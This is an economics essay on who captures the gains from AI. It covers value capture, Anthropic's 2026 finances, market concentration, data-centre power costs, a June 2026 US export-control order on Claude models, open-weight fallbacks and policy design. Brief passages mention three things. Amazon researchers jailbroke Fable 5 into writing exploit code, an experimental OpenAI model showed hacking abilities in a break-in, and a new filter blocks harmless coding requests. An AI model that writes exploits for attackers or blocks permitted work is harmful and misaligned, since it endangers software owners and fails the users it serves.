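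Trials that give AI to some workers within a firm cannot show how many people the firm will hire next year. To find that out, researchers would have to choose at random which firms get AI, and then count the people each firm hires.

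## How AI profits and costs are divided

When AI lets a firm do the same work with fewer people, the savings can go to the firm, its customers, the AI's maker or the maker's suppliers. Two older results in economics help predict who gets the savings.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. The share is small partly because an innovation's benefits last much longer than the profits from it. Suppose an invention saves people $100 a year forever. The inventor keeps $10 of that in the first year, but as rivals copy the invention, that amount falls by 20% each year. If $105 next year is worth the same as $100 now, the inventor keeps 2% of the total value.

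MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for its planned share sale. If Anthropic keeps 2.2% of the value it creates, as innovators usually do, that valuation implies a total of $68 trillion to $91 trillion, most of the world's annual output. Investors seem to expect either that one company will create benefits on that scale or that AI makers will keep far more than 2.2%.

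David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why inventors often lose out and who profits instead. The British company EMI launched the CT scanner in the early 1970s but left the business within about a decade. Hospitals needed training, servicing and a sales force they trusted, which American rivals such as General Electric already had. In Teece's framework, which also appears in *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, who profits depends on how easily others can copy the invention, whether the industry has settled on a standard design, and who owns the *complementary assets*, the other things customers need to use the invention. If copying is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the scarcest of these assets.

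### The scarce parts of the AI supply chain

Applied to AI, Teece's argument gives each group a different bargaining position.

| Group | What it has that others need | What limits its profits |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Advanced chips, which few companies can make | Large customers designing their own chips |
| Cloud companies | Data centres with power and chips already in place | Competition from other cloud companies |
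| Model developers | The most capable models | Rivals with similar models |
| Application firms | Customers, specialist data or a trusted product | Easy imitation, and model developers entering their market |
| Users | The choice of supplier | The cost of switching |

Chips have been the scarcest input to AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an early 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. In the three months to late October 2025, Nvidia made a net profit of about $32 billion, or 56% of its $57 billion revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about $11 billion on revenue of $33 billion, though much of its income is unrelated to AI. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter.

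Those figures fit Teece's prediction, but they come from a shortage that could end. The high profits on chips give Google, Amazon and Microsoft a strong reason to design their own, which all three do.

The groups in the table also overlap. Google designs chips, rents out computing and makes models that compete with those of its customer Anthropic. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract business relationships from over 13,000 public documents, and finds links among about 9,700 organisations. It warns that some of these links form loops, in which one company invests in another that then sends the money back, directly or through others. Such loops can make companies look more valuable than they are.

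Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is partly a loop of this kind. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Amazon agreed in April to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon's investment could cover at most a third of that spending, so most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. If Anthropic succeeds, Amazon gains as both a shareholder and a supplier.

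### How Anthropic can sell so much and still lose money

Anthropic's recent accounts show in unusual detail where an AI company's revenue goes. The table combines figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, with ratios from the research firm Sacra. The last row is revenue divided by the ratio above it.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
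|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Implied spending on compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |

Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the two quarters, and its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by about $4.3 billion. The companies that supply its computing therefore received an amount equal to roughly four-fifths of the extra revenue. Anthropic had underestimated demand and bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than booking capacity a year or more ahead.

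The operating loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Serving customers is quite cheap. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It puts computing for research and future models at $9.7 billion. The quarterly accounts show too little spending to cover both amounts, so the $9.7 billion is probably the total for all computing. That would still leave $7.3 billion for research and future models, about three times the amount spent on serving customers.

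A company can therefore make money on every model and still report a loss every year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $2 billion and costs $300 million to run, for a profit of $700 million over its lifetime. But that year the company also spends $3 billion training a successor, so it reports a loss of $1.3 billion. This is a sensible investment if the successor sells well. If rivals release something just as good, the company may have spent $3 billion just to keep its market position, and its customers and chip suppliers will have gained more than its owners.

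About $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing, rather than from the costs of AI. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, what it owes these lenders is worth more, and accountants record the increase as a loss. The lenders have a matching gain on paper. These charges came to $94.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, nearly three times Anthropic's revenue, so investors have so far gained far more from Anthropic's rising value than the company has earned by selling AI.

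### Who Anthropic has promised to pay

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that leases with Google and the chip designer Broadcom make up nearly a third of this, and that deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion. Google and SpaceX also make models that compete with Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for compute.

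The payments stretch to 2045, with about half due by the end of 2030. MarketWatch puts the amount due by the end of next September at $69.8 billion. At last quarter's pace, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over four quarters, so it has to keep growing or raising money to meet these commitments and pay its staff.

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. As of June, they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If demand fell, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers much of the money. The suppliers also face risk, because if Anthropic went bankrupt it would stop paying, and the cloud companies would be left with expensive chips that lose value quickly.

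Some cloud companies also take a share of Anthropic's sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. If the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20 (an invented figure), Anthropic reports $100 of revenue but receives $80.

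Investors can share in an AI company's profits without controlling it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, through a share that carries no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Amazon or Google could therefore earn a great deal from Anthropic without being able to outvote its founders, although a supplier of scarce compute has other ways to apply pressure.

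### Will a few companies dominate?

The strongest economic reason to expect concentration is that frontier models are expensive to train but relatively cheap to run, so a company with twice as many customers can spread the training cost over twice as many sales. Korinek and Vipra also report that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled each year over the 15 years they cover.

Whether rising training costs drive companies out depends on how fast the market grows. Suppose model developers together earn $80 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and staying at the frontier costs each company $20 billion a year. The market can support four companies. If the cost per company triples to $60 billion while total earnings only double to $160 billion, the market can support two. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

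Data from use could have a similar effect, because more customers generate more data, which can improve the model and attract more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this loop at different strengths to find the conditions under which one firm displaces its competitors. The simulation cannot measure how strong the loop is in practice. Korinek and Vipra note that user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models, and that the loop can even favour firms that are behind if extra data soon stops helping much.

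They also worry that recursive self-improvement could widen the leader's advantage over its rivals, even in a market that is competitive today, especially if the leader keeps its best model to itself.

Network effects are weaker for AI than for social media. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a chatbot is about as useful to someone whose friends use a different one.

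The history of the model market is the best evidence against lasting dominance. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and some of those models were free to download. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months.

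That ranking uses the same kind of score as chess. If one model leads another by *d* points, the chance that users prefer its answer is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The top two models in November 2024 were 37 rating points apart, so users preferred the higher-rated model's answer only about 55% of the time. With products that similar, a seller who charges much more will lose customers. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

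Prices were still falling in 2026. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, or around five percentage points. Customers gained from this, but revenue still grew by 47%, so competition has not yet prevented Anthropic from selling much more at prices well above the cost of serving them. Anthropic also offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts they cannot cancel, which lowers prices now but makes switching harder later.

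The argument that AI profits will be concentrated is therefore much stronger for chips than for models. If models stay close substitutes, their developers will struggle to keep the savings from AI, unlike the bookkeeping firm's only supplier, which could take the whole rent. A few chip and cloud companies could still collect much of those savings by charging every model developer more.

### How much users gain

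Company accounts don't include consumer surplus, so AI companies' share of the benefits looks larger than it is. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to estimate this surplus by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98. Multiplied by 12 months and an estimated 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in American revenue for the leading providers.

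On those figures, users received over 90% of the combined total, which is broadly consistent with Nordhaus's 2.2%. But the two measures are not equivalent, because revenue covers costs as well as profit. People may ask for more to give something up than they would pay for it, and a few very high answers can raise an average a lot. The estimate also does not measure the harm to people who lost work because others used AI.

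Consumer surplus may make up a smaller share of the gains from AI now that companies buy so much of it. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. When an insurer saves money with Claude, whether its customers or its shareholders gain depends on competition, as in the bookkeeping example. The Japan Times' *Who gains in an AI-supercharged economy?* (2026) argues that the biggest rewards will shift from the builders of AI to its users, but many of those users are also companies.

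High profits elsewhere in the economy are not good evidence that this has happened yet. In *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Morgan Stanley's Michael Gapen attributes a $401 billion jump in American non-financial profits in the second quarter to higher prices, while costs barely moved. Axios also reports that corporate profits rose from 7.2% of national income in 1980 to 11.7% in the third quarter. Most of that rise came before firms used much AI.

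### Who owns the companies

If profits rise, they will go mainly to households with high incomes. Lichtenberg reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that the top 20% of American earners hold 87% of the shares that households own directly or through mutual funds. The estimate ranks people by income rather than wealth, and it appears to leave out shares inside pension funds, which are spread more widely. Households over 55 hold 79% by the same measure, so part of the gap exists because older people have had longer to save.

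The amounts show how differently a fall in pay would affect each group.

| American households | Shares and funds | Yearly income from work |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% of earners | $49.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| Bottom 40% of earners | $1.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

Morgan Stanley calculates that a top-earning household needs its portfolio to rise by 4% to make up for a 1% fall in pay. For the whole group, a 4% rise is worth about $2 trillion, or about 24 times the $83 billion a year lost in pay. That ratio makes sense if the fall in pay is permanent and households spend only a small part of a gain each year. By the same standard, the bottom 40% would need their shares to rise by about 25%.

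The workers whose pay suffers from AI may also be those who own few shares. Economists at the investment firm Apollo compared wages in 321 occupations with records of how people use Claude. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The gap was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while the best-paid quarter saw no significant effect. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of this result. The result also conflicts with the Danish study, which found almost no effect on pay.

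If more people owned shares in AI companies, the gains from AI could spread widely, which is the idea behind public wealth funds. At present, a boom in AI shares mostly enriches people who were already well off. Institutional investors put more than $90 billion into Anthropic in the first part of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, and much of the increase in its value therefore came before ordinary savers could buy in.

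### Who pays for the data centres

Data centres can harm people who live nearby, even if they own no shares and never use AI, through noise, water use and pollution from generators. The most disputed effect is on electricity bills. In a Politico poll that Lichtenberg cites, the share of Americans who believe data centres raise bills rose from 43% in January to nearly 60% in July.

A data centre can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds 250 million kilowatt-hours of annual demand.

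- If the grid has room to spare, the same $100 million is spread over more electricity, and the charge falls to 8 cents.
- If the grid needs new lines that cost $50 million a year and everyone shares the cost, the charge rises to 12 cents.
- If the data centre pays for the new lines itself, everyone else pays 8 cents.

Evidence from the PJM grid, which serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., suggests that data centres raise electricity bills. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. In the auction for 2025–26, the price in most of the region rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost to existing and expected data centres. Much of that money was economic rent, because it went to the owners of existing plants, who had done nothing new to earn it. Households pay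 part of this rent through their bills.

Slightly earlier national data support the opposite view. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed costs. They attributed much of the rise in prices to other causes, such as replacing old equipment and repairing storm and wildfire damage. But their data end before the higher PJM payments began in June 2025. Data centres probably did not cause most of the earlier rise in American bills, but they are raising bills now in places where supply is tight.

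Many voters already oppose data centres, though researchers have not settled this question. Data Center Watch counted 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre in their own area. New York introduced the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in July. Lichtenberg reports that by August, Democratic candidates in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania were running advertisements against data centres, and Republicans had begun to distance themselves from policies that many of them once championed.

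This opposition is weak evidence that data centres raise bills, because residents have good reasons to object even if their bills don't rise. A finished data centre employs few people, and most of its profits go to shareholders who live elsewhere.

Blocking construction can help some of the companies that voters are angry with. If enough towns refuse new data centres, compute will stay scarce, and the companies that already own data centres will be able to charge more for it. Requiring developers to pay for the power lines and plants that new data centres need would protect local households and give existing owners less of an advantage.

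## Who can be cut off from the most capable models

Access to a frontier model is useful even before it earns anyone money. A hospital can use one to find security holes in its software, and a small firm can use one to do work that used to require specialists. But customers use these models over the internet and don't hold a copy, so either the company that runs the model or the government with power over that company can cut them off.

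### The June 2026 order

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

Three days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in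 which the United States used export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The general public | Selected security partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| July 1 | The general public | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

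More than 100 American companies and institutions that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 in the first round, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Their foreign employees could use the model too. Canada's cyber defence agency also had access to Anthropic's most advanced model before the shutdown, according to the Canadian law professor Geist (2026). It was not included in the first round, so a close ally had to wait while American companies regained access.

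The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and to provide staff and compute to help test them. Customers were also affected, because a new filter on Fable 5 blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

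### Was the order justified?

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The letter also cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

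There is a serious argument for giving Mythos 5 first to the organisations that run power grids and banks. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so a few weeks' head start could help these organisations a great deal.

Anthropic objected that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

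Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but its claim about the other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. The government's case is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official also complains that Anthropic did not take the government's concerns seriously enough. A source close to the company replies that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

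Even if the danger was real, nationality was a poor way to decide who could use the models. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and the order also shut out Canadian cyber defenders. Restricting Mythos 5 to vetted users is much easier to justify than restricting Fable 5 to Americans.

### Reactions in Europe and Canada

The European Commission said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, used the episode to press for laws that would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. By the EU's own count, companies from outside the bloc supply over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property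 (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, joined calls for Europe to control its own AI (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

Buying from European companies would not by itself give Europe its own equivalent of Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* notes that Europe's AI companies have fallen behind and that the continent lacks large data centres and the power to run them.

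Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded more mildly, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to diversify. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option." Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, which could gain customers if others diversify, called the order a "massive wake-up call" in BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*.

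Geist would rather bargain with Washington. He proposes seeking a legal assurance that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones or, failing that, priority over other allies in getting access. The assurance would be worth much more than priority, since Washington could change the order of access whenever it liked. And if every ally asked for priority, most would not get it.

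### How government control differs from company control

Companies cut people off too. Anthropic had limited its first Mythos model to selected customers since April, on its own initiative, and it does not offer Claude in China. A customer turned away by one company can try a rival, since the leading models are close substitutes, but a government can restrict every company on its territory. In the same week that Mythos 5 returned to approved American users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A European firm that left Anthropic for OpenAI's newest model would probably have had to wait for that too.

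The order also shows that governments can respond quickly to AI. Officials acted three days after the release. They could move that fast because existing export law let them use a private letter, which takes effect without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

It is doubtful that export law covers this. Lawfare finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. It also points to a bill in Congress that would grant the power assumed in the letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

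Deciding who should have access, and on what terms, has been much slower than taking it away. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler has since told lawmakers that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, which suggests the scheme may not be entirely voluntary. By mid-October the administration had still not published its framework, and outsiders could not tell whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

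The June episode is weak evidence about lasting harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. The controls lasted 18 days, and on METR's recent trend, time horizons grow by about 12% in that time. A year-long ban could do much more harm.

A future ban might also be easier to keep in place. This one cut off American customers too, which gave the US government a good reason to end it quickly. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, a government could cut off only foreigners and face far fewer complaints at home.

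### Models that companies keep to themselves

Employees of AI companies have the best access, because they can use a model before anyone can buy it. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model on April 7 but did not put a model of that class on general sale until June 9. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by about half in those nine weeks. Anthropic's own lead over the public was longer than nine weeks, since its staff built and tested the model before announcing it.

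Outsiders may find out about an unreleased model only when something goes wrong. Riso (2026) recounts in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* that OpenAI paused work on an experimental model after the model showed advanced hacking abilities in the break-in at Hugging Face.

A company can extend its lead by using an unreleased model to help build the next one. Preventing this is one aim of the public research in the AI 2040 plan. The company could also use the model to look for flaws in other people's software, when the owners of that software cannot buy access to it. It is difficult to know how much companies use unreleased models in these ways, because they decide what to disclose.

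A company has commercial reasons not to hold a model back for long. It earns nothing from customers who can't use the model, but it still has to pay for training. If rivals are only a couple of months behind, they will soon sell something as good. Some delay is useful, though, because it allows time to test the model's safeguards. Before Fable 5 came out, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards.

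That testing gives a few governments access right after the company's staff. The June order restricted even the staff's access, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before its own foreign employees could use models they may have helped to build. The requirement lasted two weeks for Mythos 5, until a second letter from the Commerce Department exempted those employees. For Fable 5, it lasted until the controls ended on June 30. A government can therefore restrict who uses a model even if the company never sells it.

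### Open-weight models as a fallback

The obvious protection against a cut-off is an *open-weight model*. Its maker publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Once a government or company has a copy, nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch it off.

The best open-weight models come from China, and in June they rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios. But Opus 4.8 was still on sale during the shutdown, so open-weight models replaced little of what foreign customers had lost. They would have been a decent fallback if Anthropic had withdrawn all its models.

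In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. It was made by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models. A country without Fable 5 could still have done that routine security work. The tests did not measure the harder work that sets Mythos 5 apart.

Open-weight models are a worse fallback when progress is fast, because the same lag in months leaves them further behind in capability. Suppose they are six months behind the frontier. Their time horizon would be a little over half the frontier's at METR's older doubling time, but less than a third at the newer one.

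How much a user loses by being cut off also depends on the job. A bookkeeper needs a model that gets the accounts right, and one from last winter may do that perfectly well. Someone defending a bank needs to keep up with its attackers, so the bank is in danger if they have a frontier model and it has last winter's.

Open weights also leave people dependent on whoever controls the chips. Running a large model for a whole country takes data centres full of them, and before June, American export controls mostly covered chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Chips also have fewer sellers than any other part of the AI supply chain. A Chinese company that publishes its weights today may decide, or be told, to keep the next version private. Countries that rely on such models would then keep the old copy and fall further behind each month.

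So open-weight models are good insurance against losing AI altogether. They are much weaker insurance against losing the frontier.

### How unevenly countries use AI

A model may have few users even where people are allowed to use it. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund study, uses samples of about a million Claude conversations each, taken between January 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's software had matched each conversation to an occupational task, such as modifying software or helping with coursework, and Claude had estimated how long the task would take with and without AI.

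Their *AI concentration index* measures whether the time saved goes to well-paid or badly paid occupations. They rank a country's occupations by pay and calculate

index = (2 ÷ μ) × sum of [g × e × (R − ½)]

For each occupation, g is its share of the hours saved, e is its share of employment, and R is its pay rank, from 0 for the lowest-paid to 1 for the highest-paid. μ is the sum of g × e. A score near 1 means nearly all the savings are in the highest-paid occupations, and a negative score means they lean towards lower-paid ones.

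In Fan and Nguyen's example, a country has three equally large occupations. Food service gets 10% of the hours saved, administration 20% and software 70%. Their positions on the ladder are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the index is 0.4.

Rich countries average 0.4 to 0.5, and the United States scores 0.49. India scores 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. Many developing countries are close to 1.0, and Fan and Nguyen conclude that nearly all the gains in those countries go to a small group of professionals.

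Much of the gap between the United States and Tanzania comes from a difference in their workforces that existed long before AI, because the index depends heavily on the share of a country's workers who are professionals. American professionals already receive 84% of the time saved. If they received all of it, the American score would rise only to about 0.53, because they make up 23% of workers and managers rank above them. In Tanzania, professionals are under 5% of workers, so the same pattern of use gives a score near 1.

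The data also probably understate the range of tasks for which people in poor countries use Claude. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out tasks with too few conversations in a country, so only the most common tasks remain where few people use Claude. In 20 of the 81 countries with complete records, every remaining conversation fell into one occupational group. The records show the task but not the user's job, so helping a teenager with homework counts as saving a teacher time.

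Fan and Nguyen also estimate that AI saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined GDP of 86 countries. They multiply the hours saved by local wages. For example, they count 3.24 hours saved for each conversation about modifying software, because Claude estimated that the work would take a person 3.54 hours alone and about 18 minutes with AI.

That total is very rough. It assumes that people have 200 million conversations a week with Claude and that Claude has a quarter of the market, but neither number is known. Other reasonable guesses give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. It also assumes that people would have done all this work without AI, which is surely wrong for many conversations. The total leaves out China and companies that build Claude into their own software.

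High-income countries account for 96% of the total savings. Higher wages explain part of this, because an hour saved in Zurich is worth far more than one saved in Kampala. Comparing the savings with each group's GDP removes much of this effect, but they still equal 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income ones and 0.1% in low-income ones. Some of the remaining gap may reflect who uses Claude instead of ChatGPT or a Chinese model, because the calculation assumes that Claude's market share is the same everywhere. But that alone is unlikely to explain a roughly fortyfold difference between rich and poor countries.

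The concentration index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It fell slightly faster where English is an official language, by about 0.004 to 0.006 points per three months. Fan and Nguyen suggest that models have learned more from those countries' laws, textbooks and business documents. If they are right, a shopkeeper in Senegal may get worse answers about local tax rules than one in Ghana who pays for the same subscription.

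## Policies designed to work under several futures

A government that cannot tell how fast AI will change the economy can still compare policies by how badly each would fail. *Robust decision-making* is a method for doing this. Researchers at RAND developed it for problems such as water supply and climate change, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts run computer models hundreds or thousands of times to see how a plan performs across a range of plausible futures, instead of using them to find a single best estimate.

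### How robust decision-making works

The method has four steps, which analysts repeat until they have a policy they can accept.

1. Propose a policy.
2. Work out how it would do in many futures, including ones that seem unlikely.
3. Find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. Change the policy, often by adding a warning sign and a response, and test it again.

The third step identifies warning signs that officials can monitor. When the US Bureau of Reclamation studied the Colorado River this way in 2012, it found that Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, was in danger if the river's average flow fell below about 18.5 cubic kilometres a year and dropped below 16 during an eight-year drought. Managers could monitor the flow without first deciding which climate model was right.

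Analysts often compare policies by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 can illustrate this. In the modest scenario, office and other cognitive workers lose nothing overall. Covering their losses would cost about 1.5% of GDP in the substantial scenario, by a rough calculation from the same model's figures, and about 9% in the extreme one. Suppose a government is choosing between three policies, and any money it pays out goes first to the people who lost income.

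| Policy | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | Nothing to cover | Losses of 1.5% of GDP uncovered | Losses of 9% of GDP uncovered |
| Permanent payments worth 9% of GDP | 9% of GDP spent unnecessarily | 7.5% of GDP spent unnecessarily | Losses covered |
| Payments that start when unemployment passes 5% | Nothing to cover | Losses of 1.5% of GDP uncovered | Losses covered |

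The triggered payments do best overall, but they fail in the substantial scenario because national unemployment reaches only 4.6%, too low to trigger them. Adding a second trigger based on unemployment among cognitive workers, which rises from 2.9% to 4.5%, would be a better fix than lowering the national trigger to 4.5%, because American unemployment is often above that level for reasons unrelated to AI.

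The policy fails more badly if wages fall freely in the extreme scenario. Cognitive workers then lose much of their pay but few lose their jobs, so neither trigger would start the payments. The policy also needs a trigger based on wages.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) suggests different policies for unemployment of about 5% and about 10%, and uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger. It also advises governments to watch wages and the labour share. The wage-collapse case suggests that those signals should be able to trigger help even when the unemployment rate does not.

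Triggers are useful only if the government can act on them. Anthropic points out that many American states took months to deliver emergency unemployment benefits in the pandemic because their computer systems were old. A better payment system is worth building in all three scenarios.

RAND's book on the method, which uses global environmental sustainability as its example, has a section called "No Fixed Strategy Is Robust", which is the argument for an adaptive plan. But the method protects only against the futures its users include. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios stop in 2030 and leave out AI that speeds up its own development, so a policy that works in all three could still fail in a faster transition.

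### Policies on speed

Slowing AI down would give every other policy more time to work. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks governments to prepare for a slowdown but does not call for one now. Governments would lose little by preparing for a slowdown that was never needed.

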